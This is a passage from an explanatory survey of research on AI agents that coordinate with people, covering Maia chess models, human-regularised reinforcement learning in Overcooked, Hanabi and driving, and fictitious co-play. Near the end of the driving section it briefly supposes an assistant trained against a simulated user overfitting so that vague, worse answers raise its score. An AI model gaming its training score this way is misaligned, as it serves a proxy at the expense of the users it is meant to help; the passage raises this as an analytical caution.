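A language model trained on text from all over the world might be a cheaper substitute for sampling people in many countries, but it is hard to know whose behaviour the model reproduces. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people who had taken part in coordination experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Local culture had shaped many of the human choices. When the cultural cue was salient, a language model could identify it and coordinate much better, but it sometimes missed preferences that were highly specific to one place.

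In one test, with a prompt that drew attention to culture, the model's coordination score was 4.74 when the task was to match and 4.67 when it was just to pick an option. Random choice would score 1, and people scored substantially lower than the model. But a model that is more consistent than people is a poor sample of them. If a model always chose "heads", a designer relying on it would pick the right word for Schelling's respondents but would expect it to succeed every time, when it would actually succeed 86% of the time. If people were divided 70 to 30, such a model's answers could omit the minority's choice entirely.

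Models also differ from people in how they settle on a convention. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared human pairs, model pairs and mixed pairs over several rounds of a communication task. Human pairs quickly arrived at short descriptions based on analogies, such as what a shape resembles. Model pairs produced long geometric descriptions and did not shorten them. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a convention that the model didn't adopt. So even if a model predicts a population's first choices well, a designer would have to check separately whether it predicts the later ones.

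### Predicting chess moves by rating

People also differ in skill, and online chess provides unusually detailed evidence of this. A chess rating is a number that rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) used games from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was then 1525. Most chess programs look for the best move, but their program, Maia, predicts the move a person would make. They trained nine versions of it, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900.

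They then tested the programs on about 500,000 positions from each band. The Maia models predicted between 46% and 53% of moves, and each did best at or near the level it had trained on. The lowest score, 46%, was for the 1900 model predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, and it was still as good as the best result from Leela, a superhuman program trained by self-play. Stockfish, another superhuman program, predicted between 33% and 41%.

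Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it weaker but didn't make it play more like a human. Every limited version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and the version with the deepest search predicted moves best overall. A designer who needs to represent weak players therefore can't just weaken a strong program, and needs data on the characteristic mistakes those players make.

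Later models cover the range of skill more smoothly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine models with a single one, trained on 169 million games, which takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves in a standard test set, compared with 52.0% for *Maia-2* and 51.6% for the original Maia models. No model could get close to 100%, because different people make different moves in the same position.

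Predictions also improve when the model has more information about the situation. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes the clock as input as well as the board. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were about to run out of time. The comparison somewhat favored the new model, because Maia-3 had not been trained on moves made in severe time trouble. But scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points, so the clock seems to account for most of the advantage, and a 1500-rated player with five seconds left is in effect a different partner from the same player with five minutes left.

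These projects also had to choose a population, and they made part of that choice while preparing their data. Most Lichess games are between players of middling strength, so Monroe and colleagues resampled them to make all skill levels count equally. That is a sensible way to learn about beginners and experts, but an agent on Lichess would meet them less often than they appear in the resampled data. The team also discarded moves made under time pressure, which leaves out some of the situations where people are most likely to need help.

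### Why the strongest player may be a poor partner

People often try a computer's recommended chess move and then find that they can't follow it up. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites evidence that experts plan further ahead than novices, which may help explain this. Suppose the strongest available move gives a team a 90% chance of winning if the next player finds the right continuation, and 20% otherwise, while a simpler move gives 65% whoever plays next. If the next player is a novice who finds the continuation 30% of the time, the strong move gives a 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41% chance, so the simpler move is better. With an expert who finds it 90% of the time, the strong move gives an 83% chance and is the better choice.

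In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with teams of two programs sharing one side of a chess game. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides which teammate makes it, and the teammates can't consult. In the other version, hand and brain, the stronger teammate names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses a move with it. The weaker teammate was the Maia model of 1100-rated players, who are at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team was Leela and the same Maia model.

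One agent looks two moves ahead, allows for either player on each team being the one to move, and picks the move with the best expected result. With draws counted as half a win, its tag team scored 66.5% against Leela's. The same agent scored 14% when it played alone against Leela in ordinary chess. Being weaker was not an advantage by itself, since a team of two Maia models scored only 7.5%.

The gain came from the weak teammate's moves. The look-ahead agent's own moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, so the agent did 0.21 points worse per move. But its weak teammate's moves reduced that chance by 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's teammate, so the teammate did 0.84 points better per move.

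Part of that gap came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which has little to do with being a good partner. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one version that only set traps, which scored 62.5%, and another that only helped its teammate, which scored 57.0%. Helping a weak partner was enough to beat a much stronger player's team, though by a smaller margin than the headline figure.

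They also built agents for the Maia model of 1900-rated players and then swapped the partners. These are the tag-team scores of the look-ahead agents, in per cent:

| Agent | With the 1100 model | With the 1900 model | Average, equal weights | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 1100 | 66.5 | 53.0 | 59.75 | 53.0 |
| Built for 1900 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 60.25 | 55.0 |
| Each partner gets its own agent | 66.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 65.5 |

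With equal weights, the agent built for stronger players (rated 1900) is slightly ahead. The agent built for novices takes the lead when novices make up more than about 52% of partners. When they make up 70%, it averages 62.5% and the other agent 58.2%. By the worst-group criterion, the agent built for stronger players is better whatever the proportions. These comparisons all assume that a percentage point is worth the same to both groups. Using a separate agent for each group gains about six points over using either agent alone, and is feasible here because chess sites record their players' ratings.

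Training separate versions for partners of different skill levels isn't always worth the trouble. In hand and brain, a version of Leela retrained on games with the 1900 model scored 54% with both novices and stronger players. The version retrained with the 1100 model scored 56% with novices but 37.5% with stronger players. Adding the second version would therefore improve the novices' score by only two points and wouldn't help the stronger players. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents built for weak players take risks to exploit other weak players, and that these risks backfire against opponents good enough to see through them.

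A rating also describes a person only roughly. Hamade and colleagues paired their look-ahead agent with models of 23 individual Lichess players and let it plan using the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. For two other players, their agents scored 68% and 66.5% when they planned with the player's own model, and 57% and 53% when they planned with a general model. Individual models need data about each person, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a way to adapt *Maia-2* to individual players that, according to Monroe and colleagues, takes only a small number of games.

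None of these partners was human. Hamade and colleagues list tests with human players as a next step, and their results could change if real novices respond to a strong teammate in ways that Maia doesn't predict. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people played hand and brain with a Maia teammate, but everyone's teammate played at a rating of 1500, so the study couldn't test whether a partner matched to the person's skill would have been better.

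### Similar behaviour and different scores

Supporters of human compatibility can reply that people vary within limits, and that researchers can measure those limits. Some of the evidence supports them. Most players in both India and the United States chose the equal split. Henrich and colleagues concluded that there are "certain constraints on the plasticity of human sociality", despite the variation they found. The Maia models for different ratings predicted the same move in 65–79% of positions, and even the least similar pair agreed more often than any Maia model did with Leela or Stockfish. (Individual people probably agree less than this, because each model names only the likeliest move for its level.)

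An agent's scores can vary widely even among people who behave similarly. British and French drivers do almost everything the same way, but they drive on opposite sides of the road, which is enough to cause a crash. In chess, the Maia models for players rated 1100 and 1900 agreed on 65% of moves. Yet three of the six agents that Hamade and colleagues built to play with the 1100 model lost to Leela's team when paired with the 1900 model. All six agents built for the 1900 model beat Leela's team when paired with the 1100 model, so a single agent can sometimes serve a wide range of people. Testing an agent with each group is necessary because the similarity between groups isn't enough to predict whether it will work with all of them.

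Such tests need enough people from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 1,000 partners estimates one agent's average score to within about 0.043, with 95% confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a minority makes up 3% of the population, the sample will contain about 30 of its members, which gives an estimate of the agent's average score with them only to within about 0.25. An agent could fail badly with the minority and still have a high, precisely measured overall average. The designer can improve the minority estimate by sampling more of its members, then weighting each group by its share of the population when calculating the overall average.

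That remedy depends on knowing that the minority exists. As Brookings explains, economists had found that pairs who interact repeatedly almost always learn to cooperate efficiently, but every participant in those experiments was a student at a US university. Recruiting more of these students would have made the estimate more precise but would not have shown how high-caste men in Uttar Pradesh react to a failed attempt to cooperate.

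## Training an agent on records of how people act

After choosing a population and recording how its members act, a designer still has to train an agent on the records. How many records this takes depends on what the designer can assume. For example, if the designer can assume that everyone in a town drives on the same side of the road, records of a few cars are enough to show which side, and the agent can learn the rest of driving by practising in a simulator.

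### Picking out a group's convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, turned this idea into a training method. They assume that the group the agent will join already plays some equilibrium. In principle a designer could list every equilibrium of the game and keep the one that best fits the observations, but a game of any size has too many. Their method adds a second term to ordinary self-play. Each simulated player adjusts its strategy π to raise

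expected score + λ · Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded situations s and the action a that a member of the group took in each. The sum is largest when π gives high probability to the recorded actions, and the weight λ sets how much this counts relative to the score. Raising the second term alone would be behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the action that a person took in each recorded situation.

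In one test, ten cars crossed a small grid and lost points for collisions. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. An agent trained with the augmented method learned the convention of the group it was about to join from just 20 recorded actions, two for each car. Behavioural cloning from the same 20 actions failed because they were too few for a car to learn how to reach its destination, even though they showed which side to take.

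The second test was a language game in which a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to visit. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Cloning was enough to train the speaker, who only has to learn three associations, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to navigate to the landmark. The augmented method worked for both with relatively few observations.

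The third was a version of the Stag Hunt, the game that Brooks, Hoff and Pandey used in Uttar Pradesh. Two players earned 5 points each for catching a stag together, or 1 point for gathering a plant alone. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting earns nothing while the partner is still learning. Augmented agents often learned this better convention after seeing a moderate number of actions by established hunters. They then scored more with a hunter than two self-play agents scored together.

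Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a result about a simpler learning rule, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current strategy. The outcome depends on the starting strategy, and they start from a random one changed to match the recorded actions. The theorem covers games in which the process always settles and a player who moves closer to a convention gives the partner a reason to do the same. In these games, every random strategy that would lead to the group's convention without the change still does with it, and a well-chosen observation makes more of them lead there.

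Forcing the players to keep to the recorded actions throughout would be riskier. Suppose five players each choose A or B and score a point for every other player who matches them. If one player must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, which would not be stable if the fifth were free to switch. The weight λ may therefore need to fade to zero during training, although a fixed weight caused no problems in these experiments. All the partners were programs that had already settled on a convention, so the experiments did not test groups without one.

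### A cloned partner in the kitchen

People often don't play an equilibrium strategy. A person playing *Overcooked* may hesitate, walk into their partner or fetch a dish that nobody needs. Carroll and colleagues therefore used records of human play only to model the partner, then trained the agent solely to maximize its score when paired with that model.

| Step | Input | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
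| Record | People from the chosen population doing the task | Cover the situations the agent will meet | Pairs (s, a) of a situation and the action taken in it |
| Clone | The pairs | Maximise Σ log τ(a \| s) | A model τ that gives the probability of each human action in each situation |
| Embed | The game and τ | None: τ now chooses the partner's moves | A game for one player |
| Train | The one-player game | Maximise the expected score | An approximate best response to τ |

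With Schelling's 42 respondents, the second step means choosing the probability h of "heads" that maximises 36 log h + 6 log(1 − h), which gives the observed frequency, h = 36/42. In a game with more situations than anyone could record, τ is usually a neural network, which must estimate what people would do in unrecorded situations that resemble the recorded ones. The third step works because the agent can treat a partner with a fixed strategy as part of the environment, like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook.

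Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and kept between 12 and 17 games for each of the five kitchens. They discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. They then divided each kitchen's games in two and cloned a model from each half. The agent trained with one clone and met the other only in the test, where it served as a human proxy, a program that stands in for people. Because they had so little data, they described each situation to the clones with 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion. They also made a clone take a random action if it had stood in the same place for three steps.

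In four of the kitchens, the agent trained first with copies of itself and moved to the clone gradually. Agents that had started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the cooking.

Self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even a clone used directly as the agent. An agent trained with a clone as its partner did much better with the proxy, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself. The remaining gap came from differences between the clone and the proxy, even though both imitated people from the same pool.

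The test with real people had 60 participants, also from Mechanical Turk. Each played all five kitchens with either an agent trained by self-play, an agent from a small population that had trained together, or the agent trained with a clone. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its lead across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population-trained agent). In some kitchens, people also scored significantly more with it than with each other.

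Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, including many in which people ignored the task and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. When they put such games back, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). An agent will meet people who test its limits, so the result with such games included deserves as much attention as the first.

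Carroll and colleagues offer some explanations for the small gains. In Forced Coordination and in Counter Circuit, a kitchen where the best plan is to pass onions across a counter, the clones were poor models of people, so the agent had trained for the wrong partner. Real people also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which a clone cannot do. In Coordination Ring, for example, a self-play agent would keep trying to go one way round, colliding with the person until the person gave way, while the clone-trained agent could lead or follow.

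Practice with an erratic partner might make any agent more robust, even if the partner doesn't act like a person. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because the population-trained agents had practised with several partners and still had the same problem. But that population had only three members, so it was a weak test of whether practising with varied partners makes an agent more robust.

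### A good predictor can be a bad partner

A clone learns from situations that people got into. A mistake may put it in a situation that isn't in the records, where its next action is little better than a guess and may take it even further from what it learned. If it has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one over the 80 steps of a short driving scene is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%.

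Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to imitate the recorded actions of one human-driven car in each of 200 traffic scenes. The agent correctly predicted 97–99% of a human driver's actions, but when it drove every car in those scenes, only half reached their destinations.

A model can predict people's actions accurately and still fail completely at the task. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained clones of human *Overcooked* players on one game from each of 20 kitchens, without hand-picked features. The clones were meant to work in any of about 10¹³ kitchens, but they never delivered a soup. People wait in about 55% of time steps, so a model that always predicts waiting is right more than half the time. The clones had learned to give waiting far too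 much probability.

To fix this, they assumed that people act more like experts than like random number generators. They first trained an agent by self-play in many kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for the human model and adjusted it to fit the records. The model then needed the scarce data only to learn how people fall short of expert play. These models delivered soups at a rate much closer to that of the cooks they imitated. But their prediction error was almost the same as that of the clones that delivered none, so a designer comparing models by prediction error alone would have had no reason to prefer them.

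Best responses to the plain clones did worse than self-play agents. Best responses to the improved models scored highest in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. All the cooks in this study, including those who supplied the records, were simulations fitted to human play. The study therefore shows that the method needs less data, but it does not show how well the method would work with people.

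Training a best response to the clone makes the clone's errors more harmful, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the score. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent may discover odd signals that the clone happens to respond to well. A person who receives the same signal may be confused, or may decide that the partner makes no sense and give up. In their Hanabi experiments, two copies of a clone averaged 19.72 points. A best response to that clone averaged 23.19 with it, but 16.73 in games with 56 people of varied skill. Some of that drop may reflect how well those people played, but even before the test, Hu and colleagues suspected that a score of 23.19 with such a weak partner was a sign of overfitting.

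### Paying a price for unusual actions

Human-regularised reinforcement learning trains an agent for reward with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky's version, the agent's strategy π maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [ rₜ − λ · D(τ ‖ π) ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count less, τ is the cloned model and λ is the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities in the current situation are from the clone's:

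D(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a) · log( τ(a) / π(a) ).

If the clone keeps right with probability 0.9, an agent that keeps right with the same probability incurs no penalty. The divergence is 0.37 for an agent that keeps right half the time and 1.76 for one that keeps left with probability 0.9. The penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of taking an action that people sometimes take approaches zero.

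The heads-or-tails game with Schelling's respondents shows what the weight does when the model of people is exactly right:

| Weight λ | Agent says "heads" with probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

At a weight of zero the agent plays the best response, and at a very high weight it merely imitates people. With a perfect model, then, the penalty can only lower the score. It earns its place when the model is wrong, because it discourages the agent from going where the clone has no experience and its reactions mean little. (How much a wrong model can cost is a separate question, with mathematical bounds of its own.)

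In self-play, the penalty also helps the agent choose between conventions. Even a small penalty tips simulated drivers towards the human side of the road if they start out undecided between left and right. But if they have already moved far towards the other side by chance, a small penalty may not outweigh the disadvantage of being the only one to switch.

If the weight is too high, the agent copies mistakes, including ones that people never made. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reconstructed actions from sensor data, and these were so noisy that replaying them sent more than 12% of cars off the road. Agents trained with a light penalty learned to ignore most of these errors and left the road only 2–4% of the time in the training scenes, but the rate rose as the researchers increased the weight.

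### Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hu and colleagues used a similar penalty in three places. They first trained a model to imitate players in about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. It correctly predicted 64% of moves in games left out of training. Because such models tend to play worse than the people they imitate, they added a search before each move, with a penalty for departing from the model's original predictions. They generated games with four different penalty weights, which produced players ranging from average to very strong, and trained a new human model on those games.

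Next, they trained an agent as a best response to the new model. When this agent compared two actions, it added 0.1 × log τ(a) to the estimated value of each. An action that people choose half the time loses 0.07 points, and one that they choose once in a thousand times loses 0.69, so the rarer action needs an estimated value at least 0.62 points higher to be chosen. The finished agent also looked ahead during real games, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in positions it had never practised.

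In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with the regularised agent and one with an ordinary best response to the original clone, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours. Random usernames and artificial pauses hid which partners were programs. The average scores, out of 25 and with standard errors, were:

| Participants | With a human expert | With an ordinary best response | With the regularised agent |
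|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

When paired with beginners and intermediate players, both agents did better than human experts, while experts did best with other experts. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to one another. Serious players also tend to use other websites, so the training records contained few of them. The agents had in effect trained for BoardGameArena's players, and they suited the typical player there better than the expert.

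The standard errors are large, partly because a team that loses its third life scores zero. Overall, the regularised agent led the human experts by 2.64 points. If the two averages were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 1.9, so it could be due to chance. With expert partners, the human experts' lead over the ordinary best response is better supported, at 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The experiment can't show whether one of the two agents is better than the other.

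A second experiment tested both agents with expert players only. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and earned $0.60 per point. The regularised agent averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, with perfect scores in 32% of them. The ordinary best response averaged 21.21 points over 111 games, with perfect scores in 23%. The p-values were 0.097 for the difference in average score and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, so the advantage of regularisation with real people is plausible but unproven. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three parts of their method separately, so it is unclear which part would be responsible for any advantage.

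### From Diplomacy to driving

The same approach was used earlier in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need each other's support to advance. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, recount that self-play could produce agents whose conventions did not carry over to human players. Adding a penalty for departing from human play, during both training and look-ahead search, produced agents that coordinated better with people.

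Researchers in this area usually measure how human-like a program is by how often it predicts the move a person made. Hu and colleagues report that look-ahead search with a well-chosen penalty played much better than a clone and predicted people's moves at least as well. With a lower penalty weight, it played even better but predicted their moves less accurately.

For their driving agents, Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured human-likeness by the average distance between an agent's path and the path that the human driver took to the same destination. They used 30 minutes of records collected by cars of the self-driving company Waymo, and rewarded agents only for reaching their destinations. With a weight of 0.06, the average distance in the training scenes fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars that reached their destinations dropped by only one percentage point. The researchers then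 put one agent at a time into 10,000 new scenes in which all the other cars replayed recorded human driving:

| Agent | Reached its destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty almost halved self-play's collision rate. The clone collided about as rarely as the regularised agent but reached its destination much less often. The replayed cars cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent, so an agent that relies on other drivers to make room will look worse than it would on a road, and one that provokes dangerous reactions will look better.

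Faster simulators have since made it possible to practise far more. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained for 140 million steps. SPACeR, a 2025 method that Cornelisse and colleagues describe, trained for a billion and used a large model of human driving built from 500,000 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues themselves trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. Their tests with replayed cars gave these results:

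| Agent | Human data | Trips completed safely | Collisions | Collisions it caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
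| Imitation without self-play | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With thirty minutes of human data, the regularised agent caused two thirds fewer collisions, but it left the road more often, so the share of trips completed safely barely changed. With only ten minutes, it was less successful overall than an agent with no human data. Of the collisions that the regularised agent caused, 2.0% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23.3% for the self-play agent. The regularised agents also kept more distance and took an average of 64 steps per trip, up from 38, so they no longer raced to the destination as agents trained only for reward tend to do.

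Cornelisse and colleagues measured human-likeness with a public benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic on measures such as speed and distance to other cars. The penalty raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data, and further data did not help. The imitation-only model scored highest, at 0.755, but completed far fewer trips. An agent can therefore resemble people without working well alongside them, so a designer has to measure both.

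Agents trained directly against the replayed cars caused even fewer collisions with them (0.2–0.3%), as a best response to those cars should. But the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when these agents drove with copies of themselves, which do react. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their regularised agents with simple rule-based cars that keep a safe gap, and with replayed cars in the 200 most difficult scenes, where the agents caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time. Researchers have tested the *Overcooked*, Hanabi and Diplomacy agents with live people, but the driving agents only with recordings and other programs.

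The four-step procedure could also train a conversational assistant. The records would be logs of past conversations, and the clone would be a simulated user that writes the next message a person might send. The assistant would then train to raise a score, such as how often it solves the user's problem. Like the Hanabi agent, it could overfit to its clone. If the simulated user accepts vague answers that a real customer would question, training will reward vagueness, and the assistant's score with the simulated user will rise as its answers get worse.

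## Whether agents can work with people without data about people

Recording people is slow and expensive, and a designer has to do it again for each new population and task. A rival approach is to have the agent practise with different artificial partners instead. If they are varied enough, it may learn to work with almost any partner, including people.

Shah, who worked with Carroll on the first *Overcooked* experiments, compared the two approaches in a 2021 issue of his AI safety newsletter, the *Alignment Newsletter*. A designer can train a system on the task of interest, such as cooking with people or with models of people, or on a broader task that, with luck, includes it. Developers of language models take the broad approach when they train a model on internet text and then prompt it to do something specific. Shah thought recent years had shown the power of broad training, but he considered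 the question open because it is often hard to aim a broadly trained system at one task. An agent trained with a model of people could, at least in theory, work faster by using the quirks of human players, which an agent that has practised only with artificial cooks won't learn.

No agent beats chance on average across all possible partners, so the broad approach can succeed only if the partners a designer chooses have enough in common with people.

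### Thirty-two cooks at three levels of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called fictitious co-play and tested it in *Overcooked*. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because these agents never meet, they may settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter.
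2. Keep three saved copies of each agent: one from before training, when it acts at random, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners of varying skill and needs no extra training.
3. Freeze the 96 partners and train a new agent as a best response to them, drawing one at random for each game. The partners can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

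When Strouse and colleagues left out the less skilled copies, the agent's average with a human proxy fell from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7, and its average with partners that act at random fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Giving the practice partners different kinds of neural network made up for part of this loss but added nothing when the less skilled copies were included.

The researchers then recruited 114 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games in five kitchens, with partners trained in different ways, and after every two games said which of the two partners they preferred. Participants earned 10 cents per dish, and their average bonus of $6.74 works out to about 3.4 dishes per game.

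Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, with an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or with an agent trained with a clone of human players (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Participants also preferred it to all three, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). It probably succeeded partly because it used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also seems to have been better at keeping out of people's way, which probably helped.

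This is good evidence that an agent can work well with people in *Overcooked* without training on records of them. It is weaker evidence that such records are useless, because the two agents differed in the variety of their partners as well as in the use of human data. The clone-trained agent had practised with a single clone, built from half of a data set of only five games per kitchen, while the other agent had practised with 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining varied partners with human-like ones might work better still.

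In the earlier experiment by Carroll and colleagues, agents from a population of three did poorly with people. Strouse and colleagues found that with a population of 32, training together worked about as well as training with a clone, so the earlier population was probably too small to show how much varied practice can help.

The researchers did use human data to design the fictitious co-play agent. They chose the number of self-play agents by testing populations of different sizes with their human proxy. The average number of deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

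### Changing the kitchen instead of the cook

In *Overcooked*, fictitious co-play supplies many partners but only a handful of kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the reverse. If u(π, σ, m) is the expected score of an agent π with a partner σ in a kitchen m, the two training goals are:

- fictitious co-play, as Jha and colleagues set it up for comparison: the average of u(π, σ, m) over many partners σ, with a separate agent for each kitchen m
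- cross-environment cooperation: the average of u(π, π, m) over many kitchens m, with copies of itself as the only partners.

Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens. Practice in many kitchens should help an agent work with strangers. An agent that trains in a single kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left, and rely on its partner to follow a matching one. When the kitchen keeps changing, these routines stop working, so the agent has to learn what the task requires and how to keep clear of whoever else is there.

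Jha and colleagues left the five standard kitchens out of cross-environment training, but agents from separate runs still worked together better in those kitchens than fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. Agents from separate runs could score well together just because every run had learned the same habit, such as always going clockwise. To check this, the researchers also paired agents trained by different methods, and cross-environment training still did better.

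They then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than the fictitious co-play agent (p < 0.001), even though only the fictitious co-play agent had trained in those kitchens. The cross-environment agent scored lower than an agent trained there with E3T, a method that adds random actions to the partner's play and teaches the agent to predict what the partner will do next.

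Participants, however, rated the cross-environment agent above all the single-kitchen agents, including E3T's. They rated their partner after each round on seven measures, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. The cross-environment agent also collided with them least often, and a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen received significantly higher ratings than the E3T agent (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent follows a person's lead even when that person has a poor plan, which would please the person but result in fewer soups. Which agent is more human-compatible then depends on whether the designer scores only soups or also the partner's experience.

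None of these agents had trained on data about people, so the study compares only data-free methods and can't show how much such data would have helped.

Changing the surroundings also removes only the conventions that depend on them. Cars that train on a million different roads could still all learn to keep left, because keeping left works on every road.

### Taking hints literally

Hanabi is harder for these methods because the agent has to work out what its partner's hints mean. Off-belief learning, which Hu, Foerster and others introduced in 2021, addresses this by having the agent interpret every earlier move as if it came from a fixed base policy, usually one that picks legal moves at random. The agent still plans as if everyone will play well from now on.

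Suppose that before anyone has played a card, a partner points out that one of the agent's cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if we ignore the cards the agent can see, the card is playable with probability 0.3. A partner who gives hints at random would be just as likely to give this hint for any other red card, so the probability stays at 0.3. An off-belief agent can't learn a private code, such as one in which "red" means that the newest card is playable, because random players don't follow it.

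Taken this literally, hints are of limited use, so the designer repeats the process with the newly trained agent as the base policy. Say this agent gives a "red" hint four times as often for a playable card as for an unplayable one. The next agent can then infer that the hinted card is playable with probability

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.63.

The agent now infers a purpose behind the hint, but that purpose derives from the hint's literal meaning. Separate training runs tend to arrive at the same conventions because each round of training starts from a fixed base policy.

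### A public test built from 147,621 Hanabi games

To compare such methods with ones that use human data, Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Its players follow the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that they learn and combine according to their skill. They average about 23 points out of 25.

The researchers published only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games, to encourage methods that need little data. They used nearly all the rest to build four human proxies, two for each team size.

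Each proxy began as a clone. These clones were unreliable even when playing with copies of themselves, scoring zero in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play, penalizing them for departing from the original clone. The resulting proxies scored zero in at most 0.34% of games and averaged nearly 23 points with two players and about 21 with three.

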